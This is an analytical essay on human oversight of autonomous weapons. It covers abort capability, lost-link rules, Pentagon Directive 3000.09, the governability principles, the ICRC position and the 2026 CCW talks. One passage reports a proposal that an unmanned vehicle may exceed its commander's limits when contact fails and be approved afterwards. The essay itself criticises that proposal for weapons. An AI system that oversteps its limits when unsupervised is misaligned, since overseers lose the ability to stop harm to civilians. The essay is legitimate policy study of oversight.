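The anthropologist Madeleine Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who is blamed when an automated system fails, despite having had little real control over it. The term refers to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (Douer and Meyer, 2018) applies the idea to people whom designers keep in the loop to handle unexpected events, even though those people may be unable to do so.

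The clinic's supervisor is in this position. The log shows that the drone raised an alert and that the supervisor did not press the button, so it is easy to make a convincing case against the supervisor. The decisions that left the supervisor only four seconds are scattered through procurement files and staffing plans. The Vincennes inquiry followed a similar pattern in part, blaming the crew more than the display that had made their mistake easier to make.

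Military law can hold commanders responsible as well as the person at the screen. Under the doctrine of command responsibility, commanders are criminally liable for crimes by forces under their control if they knew or should have known about them and failed to prevent or punish them. Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) argue in *Meaningful Human Command* that a hierarchy of people always makes the decisions that lead to a weapon's deployment, so a chain of responsibility always exists.

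Command responsibility doesn't fully resolve the clinic case, because it requires a crime by a subordinate. The supervisor has committed none, and the drone cannot commit one. Prosecutors would have to charge the commander for the commander's own decisions, which brings back the problem of proving intent or knowledge. If several people each made a small contribution, a court may be unable to convict any of them.

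Blame does not always fall on the operator, so the pattern Elish describes is a risk rather than a rule. In December 2021, for example, the Pentagon announced that it would punish nobody for the Kabul strike. An army could reduce the risk by recording how long each supervisor had to act, how clear the picture was and how many weapons they were watching, so that investigators can see what the supervisor could have done.

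### Control that varies with the weapon

"Meaningful human control" means that human involvement in an attack must be informed and effective rather than nominal. Amoroso and Tamburrini derive three requirements from it. A person must be able to prevent a malfunctioning weapon from harming civilians, must be in a position to bear criminal responsibility if the weapon breaks the law, and must make the decisions that affect people's lives and property.

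They argue that no single standard can meet these requirements for every weapon. The Dutch government's approach is for commanders to exercise control when they plan an attack, which would leave a loitering weapon unrestrained after launch. A ban on all autonomy would outlaw ship and base defences that few people object to. So they propose "bridge rules", which specify a level of control according to what the weapon does, where it operates and how it works:

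- If a weapon only defends against objects such as incoming shells, and its surroundings are predictable, a supervisor with a veto may be enough.
- If people chose the target when they planned the attack, an operator must confirm that nothing relevant has changed.
- If the weapon attacks people or occupied vehicles in a place without civilians, such as the high seas or a desert, a person must approve each target.
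- In all other cases, a person selects the target, either unaided or from the software's suggestions.

States would have to agree on any exception to the last rule. Searching for long periods, learning from data and operating in swarms are all reasons for stricter control. Under these rules, the drone that hit the clinic should not have been choosing targets in a town, so nobody would have had to correct it in four seconds.

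Amoroso and Tamburrini support their caution with the history of the Brimstone, a British missile that can search for targets within an area its operator has designated. An early version worked only this way, and the British found it incompatible with their rules of engagement in Afghanistan. The Royal Air Force then had the missiles modified so a person could select the target with a laser.

The proposal treats a veto as enough control where the surroundings are "sufficiently structured", and that phrase is its weak point. A quiet sea may meet that description until a fishing boat appears. Stricter control can also fail, because a wrong suggestion can mislead the person choosing, as the Tomahawk experiment showed.

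### Command instead of control

*Meaningful Human Command* (Devitt, 2023) addresses the problem that some weapons act too fast for people to follow and others so slowly that people lose concentration. It proposes that commanders write an "advance control directive", modelled on the instructions patients sign about their care in case they later become unable to decide. Commanders would first study the weapon in simulations slowed down or sped up to a human pace, which would give them time for careful thought that the clinic's supervisor never had. But the directive can cover only what they thought of beforehand, which may not include the smoke over the clinic.

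Hepworth and colleagues use the same name for a different proposal. They argue that control conflicts with autonomy, since constant supervision gives up the machine's speed and depends on a link that an enemy can cut. They would instead extend mission command, the practice of telling subordinates what to achieve and letting them decide how, to machines. The machine would act within the commander's intent, and the military unit as a whole would be accountable.

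In one example, an uncrewed vehicle is carrying a wounded soldier to hospital. The commander tells it to report any detour that adds more than 5 per cent to the journey time. A fallen tree forces a 7 per cent detour, but the vehicle's report does not get through. It takes the detour anyway because the commander wanted the soldier saved, and the commander approves when the report arrives.

Letting a machine exceed its limits when it loses contact is sensible for an ambulance but alarming for a weapon. A drone that did this would be most free to attack when nobody could stop it. A commander can approve an ambulance's detour partway through, but approval that comes after a weapon has struck is too late to protect anyone. Human subordinates who exceed their orders can also explain themselves and face punishment. Hepworth and colleagues accept that mutual trust, a principle of mission command,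 doesn't apply to machines.

Their argument is stronger for a weapon that has lost its link, because only orders and limits set in advance can then protect civilians. That is a reason to make the limits strict, but it doesn't show that an army should give up the ability to call off an attack while the link works.

### Measuring the supervisor's share

The ResQu model tries to calculate how much a person contributes to what a system does. It uses entropy, a measure of uncertainty. The result of a fair coin toss has an entropy of one bit, and a certain outcome has none. For a weapon whose software classifies objects and whose operator has the final say, the formula is:

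human responsibility = H(Z|Y) ÷ H(Z)

Here *Y* is the software's classification and *Z* is whether the weapon attacks. H(Z) is the uncertainty about *Z*, and H(Z|Y) is the uncertainty that remains for someone who knows *Y*. If the software's classification always predicts the outcome, the person contributes nothing and scores 0.

Douer and Meyer applied the formula to a simulated operator who uses the software's advice as well as possible. When the software was more than twice as good as the operator at telling targets from other objects, the operator's share fell below 20 per cent. When it was more than three times as good, the share was close to zero, provided that the operator and the software gave the same weight to each kind of mistake. They conclude that a policy of keeping a human in the loop can be misleading, because the person may have almost no influence on the outcome.

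Suppose the software examines 2,000 objects and labels 1,000 as targets, five of them wrongly.

| What the supervisor does | Score |
|---|---|
| Always follows the software | 0% |
| Stops the five mistaken attacks and changes nothing else | About 2% |
| Reverses one decision in ten at random | About 47% |
| Ignores the software and tosses a coin | 100% |

The formula measures how much the supervisor changes the outcomes, whether or not the changes are good, so a perfect supervisor scores 2 per cent and one who attacks at random scores 100. Douer and Meyer assume a rational operator in their own application, which rules out the random attacker, but the perfect supervisor still scores low. The formula also averages over all decisions, so the score is of little use in judging the one that mattered at the clinic.

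Douer and Meyer acknowledge that the model also leaves out time. It can therefore give the same score to an operator who must approve an attack and one who must stop it, and it treats four seconds to act the same as four minutes.

### Half marks for an abort that may not work

Nayak and colleagues published a scale for autonomous cyber weapons in October 2026. It weights five factors, each scored from 0 to 1: how well the state understands the weapon (0.25), how well it can predict the weapon's targets (0.25), whether it can override the weapon (0.30), how long it has to intervene (0.10) and whether it can audit the weapon's actions afterwards (0.10).

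Nayak and colleagues score override at 0 if there is no way to abort, 0.5 if aborting needs a channel that may be unavailable during the operation, and 1 if a designated operator can always abort. None of the eleven cyber operations they studied scored above 0.61 for override, and the operations' total scores ranged from 0.19 to 0.66. A hypothetical, well-governed defensive system scored 0.91. Three separate runs of a language model using the same criteria produced scores of only 0.80 to 0.82 for that system, below the pass mark it had originally cleared. Nayak and colleagues describe their weights and scores as illustrative.

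The pass mark rises with the probability that the target is civilian. When that probability is 85 per cent, the pass mark is 0.875. A drone with a jammable link, if given half marks for override, could score at most 0.85 and would fail. At 50 per cent, the pass mark drops to 0.63, so a drone with no abort function at all could pass with 0.70 if it scored perfectly on everything else. Nayak and colleagues recognise this problem and require a separate check of each of the five scores.

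A score of 0.5 is a reasonable way to show that a documented abort function may not work in the field, but it doesn't show what happens when the channel fails. A weapon that stops when it loses the permission signal and one that continues attacking could both score 0.5. The scale also doesn't measure whether the operator is paying attention or is allowed to abort without asking a superior. Because time to intervene has a weight of only 0.10, the drone that hit the clinic would lose at most 0.10 points for giving its supervisor four seconds to act.

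## What do states and armed forces require?

No army has to reach the pass mark that Nayak and colleagues propose, but American forces must follow the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 on autonomous weapons. NATO and a larger group of states have made looser political commitments. The Red Cross wants a treaty with stricter rules, but states have not yet agreed to negotiate one.

### Directive 3000.09

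The Department of Defense first issued the directive in 2012 and replaced it in January 2023 with *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It is an internal order that binds the American armed forces. Because it is neither a statute nor a treaty, the department can rewrite it, and a foreign government whose citizens die in a strike could not sue for a breach. It does not apply to mines, so it probably does not cover the Captor, a moored mine that releases a torpedo.

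The definition of an autonomous weapon hardly changed between the two versions. The Pentagon dropped the word "human" before "operator" but defined an operator as a person (Human Rights Watch, 2023).

The directive mainly requires that a weapon's design allow those who command and operate it to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment", but it does not define "appropriate". A commander who studies a map, chooses a search area and launches a drone has exercised judgment, and so has a supervisor who examines each target. However, if a school bus enters the area an hour after launch, only the supervisor can stop the drone from attacking it.

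A second requirement concerns time and place. A weapon must complete its engagements within a period and an area that match the intentions of its commander and operator. If it cannot, it must "terminate the engagement or obtain additional operator input before continuing". This is the nearest thing in the directive to a general duty to stop, but it covers few of the errors a supervisor might want to correct:

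- If a drone strays outside its search area, it must stop or ask.
- If it mistakes a tractor for an armoured vehicle inside the area and on schedule, the clause probably doesn't apply, because the drone is where its commander wanted it.
- If soldiers get off a bus before the drone strikes it, the clause probably doesn't apply either.

The weapon can also comply without anybody watching, since a timer and a navigation receiver are enough to detect that it has exceeded its limits. The clause is still useful when the link fails, because a drone that has left its area and cannot get further input from its operator has to end the attack.

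The directive also requires "clear procedures for trained operators to activate and deactivate system functions". A crew that can switch a weapon off on the launch rail, but not in flight, might satisfy that wording.

### When an abort spares a weapon the senior review

The directive's strictest wording on intervention is in its definition of an "operator-supervised" autonomous weapon. The design must let operators "intervene and terminate engagements", even if the weapon has malfunctioned, "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". The abort window is therefore part of the definition. The missile in the earlier example would not qualify even with a working abort button, because it hit 2 seconds before a command could take effect.

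The Pentagon does not require all its autonomous weapons to meet this definition. It rewards some of those that do. Most new autonomous weapons need the approval of three senior officials before formal development and of three again before they enter service. An operator-supervised weapon can skip both reviews if it attacks only equipment, not people, and defends one of the following:

- a base with people in it, against attacks that leave very little time or come in overwhelming numbers
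- a vehicle, ship or aircraft with people on board, against the same kinds of attack
- a remotely piloted or autonomous vehicle or vessel on operations, with no condition about the kind of attack

The corresponding passage in the 2012 version covered only bases and platforms with people in them, as does the exception that Amoroso and Tamburrini propose. That limit made sense, because a ten-second veto is easier to accept when the weapon is protecting a crowded ship from a missile than when it is protecting a robot boat.

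A drone that hunts lorries in a town would have to go through the full review. Officials check, among other things, that the weapon keeps to its limits, that its design takes account of "risks to non-targets", and that lawyers have examined it. Before it enters service, they also verify that engineers can reprogram it quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour. Reprogramming might prevent a later attack on a bus, but it would not stop one already under way. Only one item on the list, a reference to the department's principles for AI, comes close to requiring an abort in flight.

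The deputy secretary of defense can waive the review in cases of urgent military need. The general design rules still apply after a waiver, but senior officials no longer check whether the weapon meets them. Outsiders can't easily tell how strictly the Pentagon applies these requirements. According to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026), the department has disclosed little about which weapons have been reviewed.

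### The rule on lost communications

In 2012, the US Department of Defense's directive on autonomous weapons barred a semi-autonomous weapon on an unmanned platform from selecting and attacking targets on its own if its communications failed or deteriorated, unless an authorised person had already selected those targets. The department left this rule out of the 2023 version.

The omission may matter less than it seems. The 2023 definition limits semi-autonomous weapons to those "intended to only engage" targets that an operator has selected. A drone built to choose its own targets whenever jamming cuts the link would not qualify, so its developers would have to submit it for review as an autonomous weapon. But the definition depends on what the weapon is intended to do, while the 2012 rule specified what had to happen when the link failed. A software fault that made a jammed drone look for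 new targets would have violated the 2012 rule, though it is less clear that the fault would change the drone's classification today.

The old rule had large gaps. It did not cover autonomous weapons, whose users most need a default for when the link is lost. It also did not stop an attack on a target that a person had already approved, such as the bus that the soldiers had since left.

The 2023 version keeps only more general language. It lists jamming and degraded communications among the causes of "failure" and requires designers to minimise the probability and consequences of failures. It adds that this "does not mean achieving the lowest possible level of risk by never engaging targets". A developer could quote that sentence to defend a drone that attacks under jamming. A drone that breaks off when its permission signal stops would comply equally well, so the directive leaves the choice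 between them to whoever designs and approves the weapon.

### A revision due in September 2026

On 5 June 2026, President Trump signed a memorandum to speed up the use of AI in the military and the intelligence agencies. The memorandum, *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (White House, 2026), gave the defence secretary 90 days to update Directive 3000.09 and provides for a yearly review. The deadline was therefore 3 September, matching the "early September" in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*.

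The 2023 version appears to be the latest published as of early December 2026. The Pentagon could have issued a newer one without releasing it, as it did in April with its targeting doctrine, which Bloomberg later obtained.

That doctrine suggests where American policy is heading. A passage quoted in NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, which carries the Bloomberg story, foresees a move from systems in which a human initiates actions to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". Humans would then be on the loop rather than in it. The doctrine adds that the speed of future wars and the progress of adversaries may require "completely autonomous systems". It also acknowledges "serious moral and legal dilemmas" and calls for ethical guidelines but does not supply them.

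A Pentagon official replied that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions, and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets by itself. The doctrine and this reply can both be true, because the doctrine describes the future and the official was describing the present. The reply is harder to reconcile with Patriot's automatic mode, unless older software of that kind does not count as AI.

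Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) of Arizona doubted that 90 days was enough to analyse the risks of a revision. His letter asked how the new directive would prevent autonomous weapons from killing American troops. He also warned that adversaries might manipulate hastily fielded systems into causing an incident, and that host countries could then restrict American bases or overflights. This is a reason to want a dependable abort, and it may matter more to the Pentagon because it doesn't rest on concern for foreign civilians.

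Meanwhile, the armed forces are reorganising to use more of these weapons. On 30 September, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, which is to begin operating by 1 October 2027 (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). Its mission is to build cheap unmanned systems quickly and in large numbers. In October, Congress was considering at least some safeguards for autonomous systems (Price, 2026, *U.S. military forges ahead on autonomous weaponry*).

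The Pentagon also has few people to oversee its AI rules. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, found that the division for responsible AI had filled three of its ten posts as of February 2026. As of April, 29 of the 64 efforts in the department's plan for responsible AI were incomplete (both figures are in Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026)). Directive 3000.09 requires weapons that use AI to be consistent with that plan.

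The GAO also surveyed officials from ten AI projects, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their system after deployment, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). This is only weak evidence about remote overwatch, because the Pentagon has more than 300 such projects, the ten were not all weapons, and monitoring a system's performance over months is different from watching it attack. Still, an official who doesn't know whether anyone will monitor a system's performance is unlikely to be sure that anyone will watch its attacks.

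### The "governable" principle

In February 2020, the Pentagon adopted five ethical principles for AI, and Directive 3000.09 applies them to weapons. Under the "Governable" principle, the Pentagon will design AI with "the ability to disengage or deactivate deployed systems that demonstrate unintended behavior". This comes closer to requiring a way to abort an attack than anything in the rules for the senior review. Because it covers "deployed" systems, it is hard to argue that a switch that works only before launch is enough.

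The principle has limits that matter for a supervisor. It applies only to AI, so a weapon that follows a few fixed rules, such as attacking anything that emits a certain radar signal, may fall outside it. It does not require a person to do the disengaging, so software that shuts itself down might comply. It also covers only "unintended behavior". Software that mistakes a tractor for an armoured vehicle is clearly not behaving as intended, but if a drone attacks a bus that soldiers left a minute earlier, its software may have worked as intended, even if nobody wanted that result.

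The directive's broader term, "unintended engagement", covers any use of force against people or objects that the commander or operator did not mean to attack. The principle would have covered the bus too if the Pentagon had tied it to that term.

NATO's defence ministers adopted a very similar principle in October 2021, as part of the alliance's AI strategy. Its version of "governability" calls for appropriate interaction between people and machines, and for the ability to take steps "such as disengagement or deactivation of systems" in response to unintended behaviour. This is a political commitment, not a treaty obligation. Because disengagement and deactivation are only examples, members can choose a different response, such as correcting the weapon's course.

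In 2023 the United States extended the same idea to other countries through the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which more than 50 states have endorsed, though Russia and China have not. The declaration is expressly not legally binding. States "should" put in place appropriate safeguards against failures, such as the ability to respond, "for example by disengaging or deactivating deployed systems". An abort, which the Pentagon's designers are to provide, is therefore only one example of a safeguard that a state ought to consider under the declaration. A state could field a drone with no abort and claim, with some justification, that it had honoured the declaration by testing the drone thoroughly and limiting where it flies.

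None of these principles covers a lost link. The texts don't specify whether a drone still has the "ability" they call for when jamming blocks its supervisor's deactivation command. The sensible reading is that it doesn't, because an ability that disappears near the target is of little use. But a ministry that wants to buy the drone will probably prefer to treat having the command as enough.

### What the Red Cross proposes

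In May 2021, the ICRC asked states to ban autonomous weapons that target people and those whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. For the rest, it proposed a combination of limits on the types of target, on the duration, area and scale of use, and on the situations in which armies use them, for example only where no civilians or civilian objects are present. It also proposed requirements for human-machine interaction to ensure "effective human supervision, and timely intervention and deactivation".

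The ICRC's wording includes "timely" and "effective", which the governability principles lack. A supervisor with four seconds to recognise a clinic through smoke has a deactivation control, but not enough time to use it. The ICRC also does not make intervention depend on unintended behaviour, so its wording covers both the tractor and the bus.

The role of the abort also differs. Under the governability principles, it may be the main safeguard against a faulty drone attacking a farmhouse. If states adopted all of the ICRC's limits, a drone would seldom be near a farmhouse, and the supervisor would step in when a limit had failed, for example if a family drove into an evacuated area.

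Robert Work's objection to a universal deactivation rule applies to the ICRC's 2021 position only if "timely" deactivation means that operators must be able to deactivate a weapon at any moment. A treaty would need to define "timely" and include a rule for when the communications link to the weapon is lost, which the ICRC's position doesn't specify.

The ICRC has kept to this position since, though its proposals are not binding. In a 2026 working paper, it again asked that targets be limited to those that are military by nature. According to A News, it repeated its call in November for the two bans and for restrictions on all other autonomous weapons.

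### The elements of September 2026

On 5 September 2026, the expert group under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons agreed by consensus on elements for a possible instrument. *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (News, 2026) explains that the group did not decide what legal force the instrument would have. The elements therefore create no new obligations, although delegations will probably treat them as the starting point for the next round.

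Some content was cut from the text to reach consensus, including, according to Human Rights Watch, references to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. All four bear on supervision. A commander who cannot predict what a weapon will do doesn't know when someone should watch it. An unreliable weapon may not respond to a command to stop. A supervisor may need to know why the software selected a vehicle to recognize that the choice was wrong, and investigators need a traceable record to find out afterwards whether there was time to intervene.

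Public accounts of the elements do not make clear whether they still include any wording on intervention or deactivation. Any such wording would lack legal force. If it was removed, a state that wants such a rule will have to persuade the others to restore it, and any one of them can refuse.

### The November conference

The convention's review conference met in Geneva from 16 to 21 November. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed formal negotiations on a binding instrument, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. The proposal failed because the convention's 128 parties decide by consensus.

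The experts have until 2028 to work out an instrument. Their mandate also lets them recommend its legal nature, so a binding protocol remains possible. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a "significant achievement", but acknowledged that the secretary-general had wanted a binding instrument by the end of 2026.

Delegates spent hours of the last night arguing over a few words. According to the Greek outlet InfoCom, diplomats told reporters that some formal sessions had been cancelled earlier because Russia objected to the rules of procedure. One diplomat from a country that wants new law called the outcome disappointing but said it "could have been much worse".

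### Who wants binding rules, and who does not

About 100 countries wanted binding rules soon, and more support an instrument of some kind. In a UN General Assembly committee in October, 163 states, more than four-fifths of the UN's members, backed a resolution calling for negotiations. The Assembly decides by majority, but in Geneva a single state can block a decision.

Supporters of a treaty give several reasons:

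- The ICRC argues that people have difficulty predicting and limiting the effects of autonomous weapons, which makes it hard to obey the rules that protect civilians.
- The UN human rights office doubts that machines can make the complex assessments the law requires, and worries about who would answer for a mistake. It also fears that armed groups and criminals will acquire weapons that target people.
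- Brazil's ambassador, Federico Meyer, complained that technology is moving faster than diplomacy, and the campaign group Stop Killer Robots says that delay puts civilians at risk.

Ukraine was among the states that supported or would accept a protocol, according to the Ukrainian outlet LB.ua, even though it has tested drones that choose their own targets. It may want to remain free to use such weapons itself and still have good reason to want limits on what Russia sends over its cities.

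The United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan for binding rules. The United States and Russia have argued for years that the existing law of war applies to these weapons, and Russia considers a new treaty premature. The United States also maintains that autonomy can protect civilians. In a 2018 paper for the expert group, it gave the example of munitions that destroy or deactivate themselves. Another reason is competition, as some senior American defence leaders believe the country may have to develop such weapons if its competitors do, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*.

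The opponents are right that existing law applies, and nobody in Geneva disputes it. But that law leaves open whether an attacker must keep the ability to call a weapon off, as the disagreement between the launch view and the control view shows, and a treaty could settle the question. The American example is also fair, because a mine that deactivates itself is safer than one that doesn't, but it supports requiring the mechanism at least as much as leaving it optional.

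Competition is a more serious obstacle. A rule that weapons must stop when the link fails would disadvantage the side that obeys it when its communications are jammed. Inspectors would also struggle to verify compliance, since a weapon's response to a lost link may depend on a single software setting. Hardware can be easier to inspect. Ukrainian investigators, for example, could tell from wreckage that the drones sent to Zaporizhzhia had no antennas for contact with an operator. A rule that every weapon must carry a receiver for stop commands would therefore be easier to check than one about how the software behaves, although it would protect fewer people.

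The Financial Times has reported that Britain could allow AI to choose targets in war, which would move it towards the opponents' practice, according to *Bloomberg узнал о внедрении Пентагоном ИИ при выборе военных целей*, an article on the Russian news site 72news.ru. The article covers the story in one line and omits the officials' reasons and any conditions they would attach, so it is weak evidence of a change in policy. Such a change would matter for overwatch because a person who no longer selects the target can protect a civilian object only by stopping the attack.

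Some observers and former military officials think states should be ready to negotiate outside the UN framework, so that no single country could veto the result. States negotiated the Ottawa Treaty on anti-personnel mines this way, but neither the United States nor Russia has joined it. An autonomous weapons treaty negotiated this way could set a strict rule on aborting attacks and on lost communication links. At first, it would bind mainly states already willing to accept such a rule, but it might gradually influence countries outside it.

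### The texts compared

| Text | Whom it binds | Abort capability | Is human judgement before launch enough? | Lost link |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09 (2023), autonomous weapons in general | US forces, as internal policy | Not required, except through the "Governable" principle for AI | Apparently yes | No specific rule, but a weapon beyond its limits must stop if it cannot reach an operator |
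| The same directive, operator-supervised weapons | US forces, as internal policy | Required, in time to prevent unacceptable damage | No | No specific rule |
| Directive 3000.09 (2012), rule for semi-autonomous weapons on unmanned platforms | Nobody since 2023 | Not required by this rule | Yes, if a person selected the target | No attack on targets that a person had not already selected |
| Pentagon's "Governable" principle (2020) | US forces, through the directive | Required for AI that behaves in unintended ways, but the stop may be automatic | No | Nothing |
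| NATO's governability principle (2021) | Nobody legally; a political commitment | Ability to respond required, with deactivation as an example | No | Nothing |
| Political Declaration (2023) | Nobody legally; a political commitment | Recommended only as an example of a safeguard | Possibly | Nothing |
| ICRC position (2021) | Nobody; a proposal | Required, and it must be timely | No | Nothing specific |
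| Expert group's elements (September 2026) | Nobody; legal nature undecided | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
| Review conference mandate (November 2026) | Sets the experts' task until 2028, with no rules for weapons | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |
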